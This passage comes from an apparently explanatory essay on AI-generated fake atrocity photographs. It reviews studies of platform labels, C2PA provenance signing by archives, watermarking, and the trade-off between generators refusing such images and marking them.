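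These uploads were an easy test, because most of the files came straight from the generator with their signals intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 existing posts on the same four platforms. Among the 400 they found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes under the European Commission's definition. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The researchers counted only pictures with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

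Even when a post has a label, users may not easily find it. Only 60% of Instagram's labels in the wider sample of 10,722 posts were directly visible, and users had to open the post's description to see the others. Instagram also requires creators to label photorealistic videos but not still images, so this rule does not cover a fake camp photograph. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that in November 2026 X was testing a new way to automatically detect and tag generated posts.

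### What labels do to belief

Labels make people less likely to believe a fake, but the effect is modest. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on misleading generated images. The label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the events shown by 0.14 standard deviations, and other wordings, such as "Manipulated", reduced it more.

That experiment included no genuine photographs. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, while a control group saw none. Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating by 0.09 points,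 or 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label worked no better.

The labels also made unlabelled images seem more genuine, by about 0.02 points. Two experiments with 11,044 participants, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, found an effect in the same direction. Some viewers apparently assume that a platform would have labelled a picture if AI had made it.

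This drawback is real but probably not decisive. Suppose a platform labels one fake in three, as in the September audit, and the German results apply. The labelled fake loses about 0.09 points of credibility and the other two gain about 0.02 each, so the three together still lose about 0.05. The unlabelled pictures that gained credibility may also have been mainly the real photographs. The gain was statistically significant for them (0.024) but not for the AI images (0.011), although the study was too small to establish a difference between the two.

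Labels cause more trouble when viewers treat them as a verdict on the caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues separated the two by pairing generated images and real photographs with both true and false claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, report results from 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU:

| Image | Claim | Effect of introducing labels |
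|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | Fewer people believed it |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed it |
| Real photograph | False | More people believed it |
| Real photograph | True | No significant change |

Where labels helped, they helped only a little. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims when the generated image had a label, and 82.1% when it did not. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall:

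d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

*H* is the share of true claims a participant accepted, *FA* is the share of false claims they accepted, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the participant was better at telling true claims from false ones. The average *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so the labels made people slightly worse at this.

The two middle rows of the table matter most for atrocities. Many fake camp photographs illustrate things that did happen, such as roll calls, hunger and deportations. A label might therefore lead some viewers to doubt the event as well as the picture. A genuine photograph of the 1921 famine misdated to 1933 would get no AI label, so viewers who rely on labels may be more inclined to believe the false date.

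*It Works When It Works* reports a more reassuring result. In two experiments with political images, labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but not whether they believed what it showed. The disagreement may come from the choice of images or the wording of the questions. None of these experiments used images of historical atrocities.

The evidence suggests that labels do not reduce trust in real photographs when platforms apply them correctly. Unlabelled photographs gained a little credibility in the German experiment, and true claims beside real photographs lost none in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Wrong labels can mislead people, however. In *It Works When It Works*, a label made people think that humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not AI had generated it. Root.cz describes how ordinary phone photographs can receive an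 AI label because the phone's software sharpened them. An archive that cleans up its scans with similar software could have the same problem.

Trust in real photographs is already low, and labels may not fix this. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the United Kingdom the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar generated image. Many participants thought even the real photograph was synthetic. Those who thought so had a lower opinion of the news outlet and less interest in its newsletter, by about 10 percentage points. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the image's origin.

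### Certifying the genuine photographs

Archives could instead mark real photographs. Camera makers and news organisations already use C2PA to certify the origin of their pictures, according to OpenAI. An archive could do the same when it scans a print, by signing a record of the catalogue number, the scan date and what it knows about the photographer and previous owners.

This would help against small edits, which Bothe finds harder to handle than wholly generated images. If someone removed a guard from a signed scan of a deportation photograph, the hash would no longer match. A museum accused of using AI could point to a scan with a trusted timestamp from before image generators existed. But it could not now add such a timestamp to a scan it made in 2005.

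But the signature cannot prove what happened in front of the camera. A digital camera can sign a picture as it takes it, whereas an archive signs a wartime photograph eighty years later. The archive's signature shows that it scanned this print and described it in these words. An archive could have signed "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa" with the wrong city, and the signature would still have been valid. A signature would also be valid on a wrong description of a print of the crucified women from *Auction of Souls*, or of the photographs of the press reenactment at Auschwitz.

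Historians still have to establish what a photograph shows. Ebbrecht-Hartmann mentions Tal Bruttmann, Stefan Hördler and Christoph Kreutzmüller, who closely analysed the Auschwitz Album and its context. An archive could attach findings like theirs to the picture in a signed record, and sign a new version if somebody corrected them. But copies with the old caption would keep circulating, and taking a screenshot removes an archive's metadata as easily as an AI generator's.

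A "genuine" label might also counter the extra trust people place in unlabelled pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a label such as "Human-made". They cite an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which putting warnings on some news headlines made people trust the headlines without warnings more. Adding "Verified" labels to some of the headlines removed this effect.

However, people might then distrust genuine photographs that nobody has certified. The Auschwitz Memorial and Yad Vashem have the staff to sign large collections, but many families with a few prints from the Ukrainian famine or the Armenian deportations do not. Some of the most valuable photographs have come from private owners, including the soldier's album that helped answer the accusations about the three hanged men. A platform that treated unsigned pictures as suspect would disadvantage such photographs.

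### Refusal, marking or both

A generator can refuse a camp scene only if it recognises one, but it can mark every picture without knowing what it shows. Marking also causes no false refusals. However, a marked picture can lose its label, and it depends on platforms to detect and display the mark. Refusal avoids both problems because the photorealistic picture is never made.

| User | Refusal with a drawing offered | Marking only | Both |
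|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gets an ink drawing | Gets a realistic picture whose marks may not show on a worksheet | Gets a marked drawing |
| Film maker | Cannot make the newsreel frame | Gets the frame, with marks that may survive copying | Needs an exception, then gets a marked frame |
| Content farm | Is refused camp scenes but not ordinary portraits | Gets both, with marks | Is refused camp scenes and gets marked portraits |

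The drawing is the safer choice for the teacher. A realistic picture of Armenian families in the desert could carry every invisible mark available, but pupils would see none of them on a printed worksheet. If a pupil photographed the page and posted it, the watermark might already have been lost in printing, while a drawing would still be recognizable as a drawing.

The film maker has the best case for marking images instead of refusing to generate them. Unlike narration or credits, an invisible watermark may remain when somebody copies a single frame. It could help a fact-checker identify a fake newsreel image of Kharkiv, if the production company's later effects had not removed it. A watermark for the whole frame would not show that the actors were real people and only the street was generated. A rival system, WAM, can mark separate areas of a picture, which would suit this mixture better.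 However, it was less reliable in Google's tests, where it detected 90.62% of watermarks after changes of random strength.

Provenance labels and watermarks can help identify some content-farm images that a refusal rule would miss. A generator has no reason to refuse a request for an old photograph of a smiling boy, but the portrait would still carry its marks when it appeared on Facebook under a survivor's name. A label might not persuade readers that the story was also false, since the commenter who spotted the fake image of a nurse at Ravensbrück still believed the caption.

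The marks could be more useful for deciding which posts Facebook pays for than for informing readers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. A platform could use it to stop paying for generated portraits of Holocaust victims, as the German memorials have asked, even if no reader noticed a label. Creators would then have less reason to make the portraits.

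Marking alone also does little to limit what a generator can produce. Google's Nano Banana Pro marked the pictures it made of the false claims NewsGuard tested, but anyone who saw a cropped copy on a platform without labels would have had no warning. OpenAI checks both requests and finished pictures before release, and also marks the images it makes. A company that added the atrocity rule to such a system would have little reason to drop the marks, because some photorealistic pictures would get through and many others would fall outside the rule.

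Neither measure works against a content farm that runs a downloaded model and leaves the watermark off. When only some AI images are labelled, some viewers might even trust the farm's unmarked pictures slightly more.
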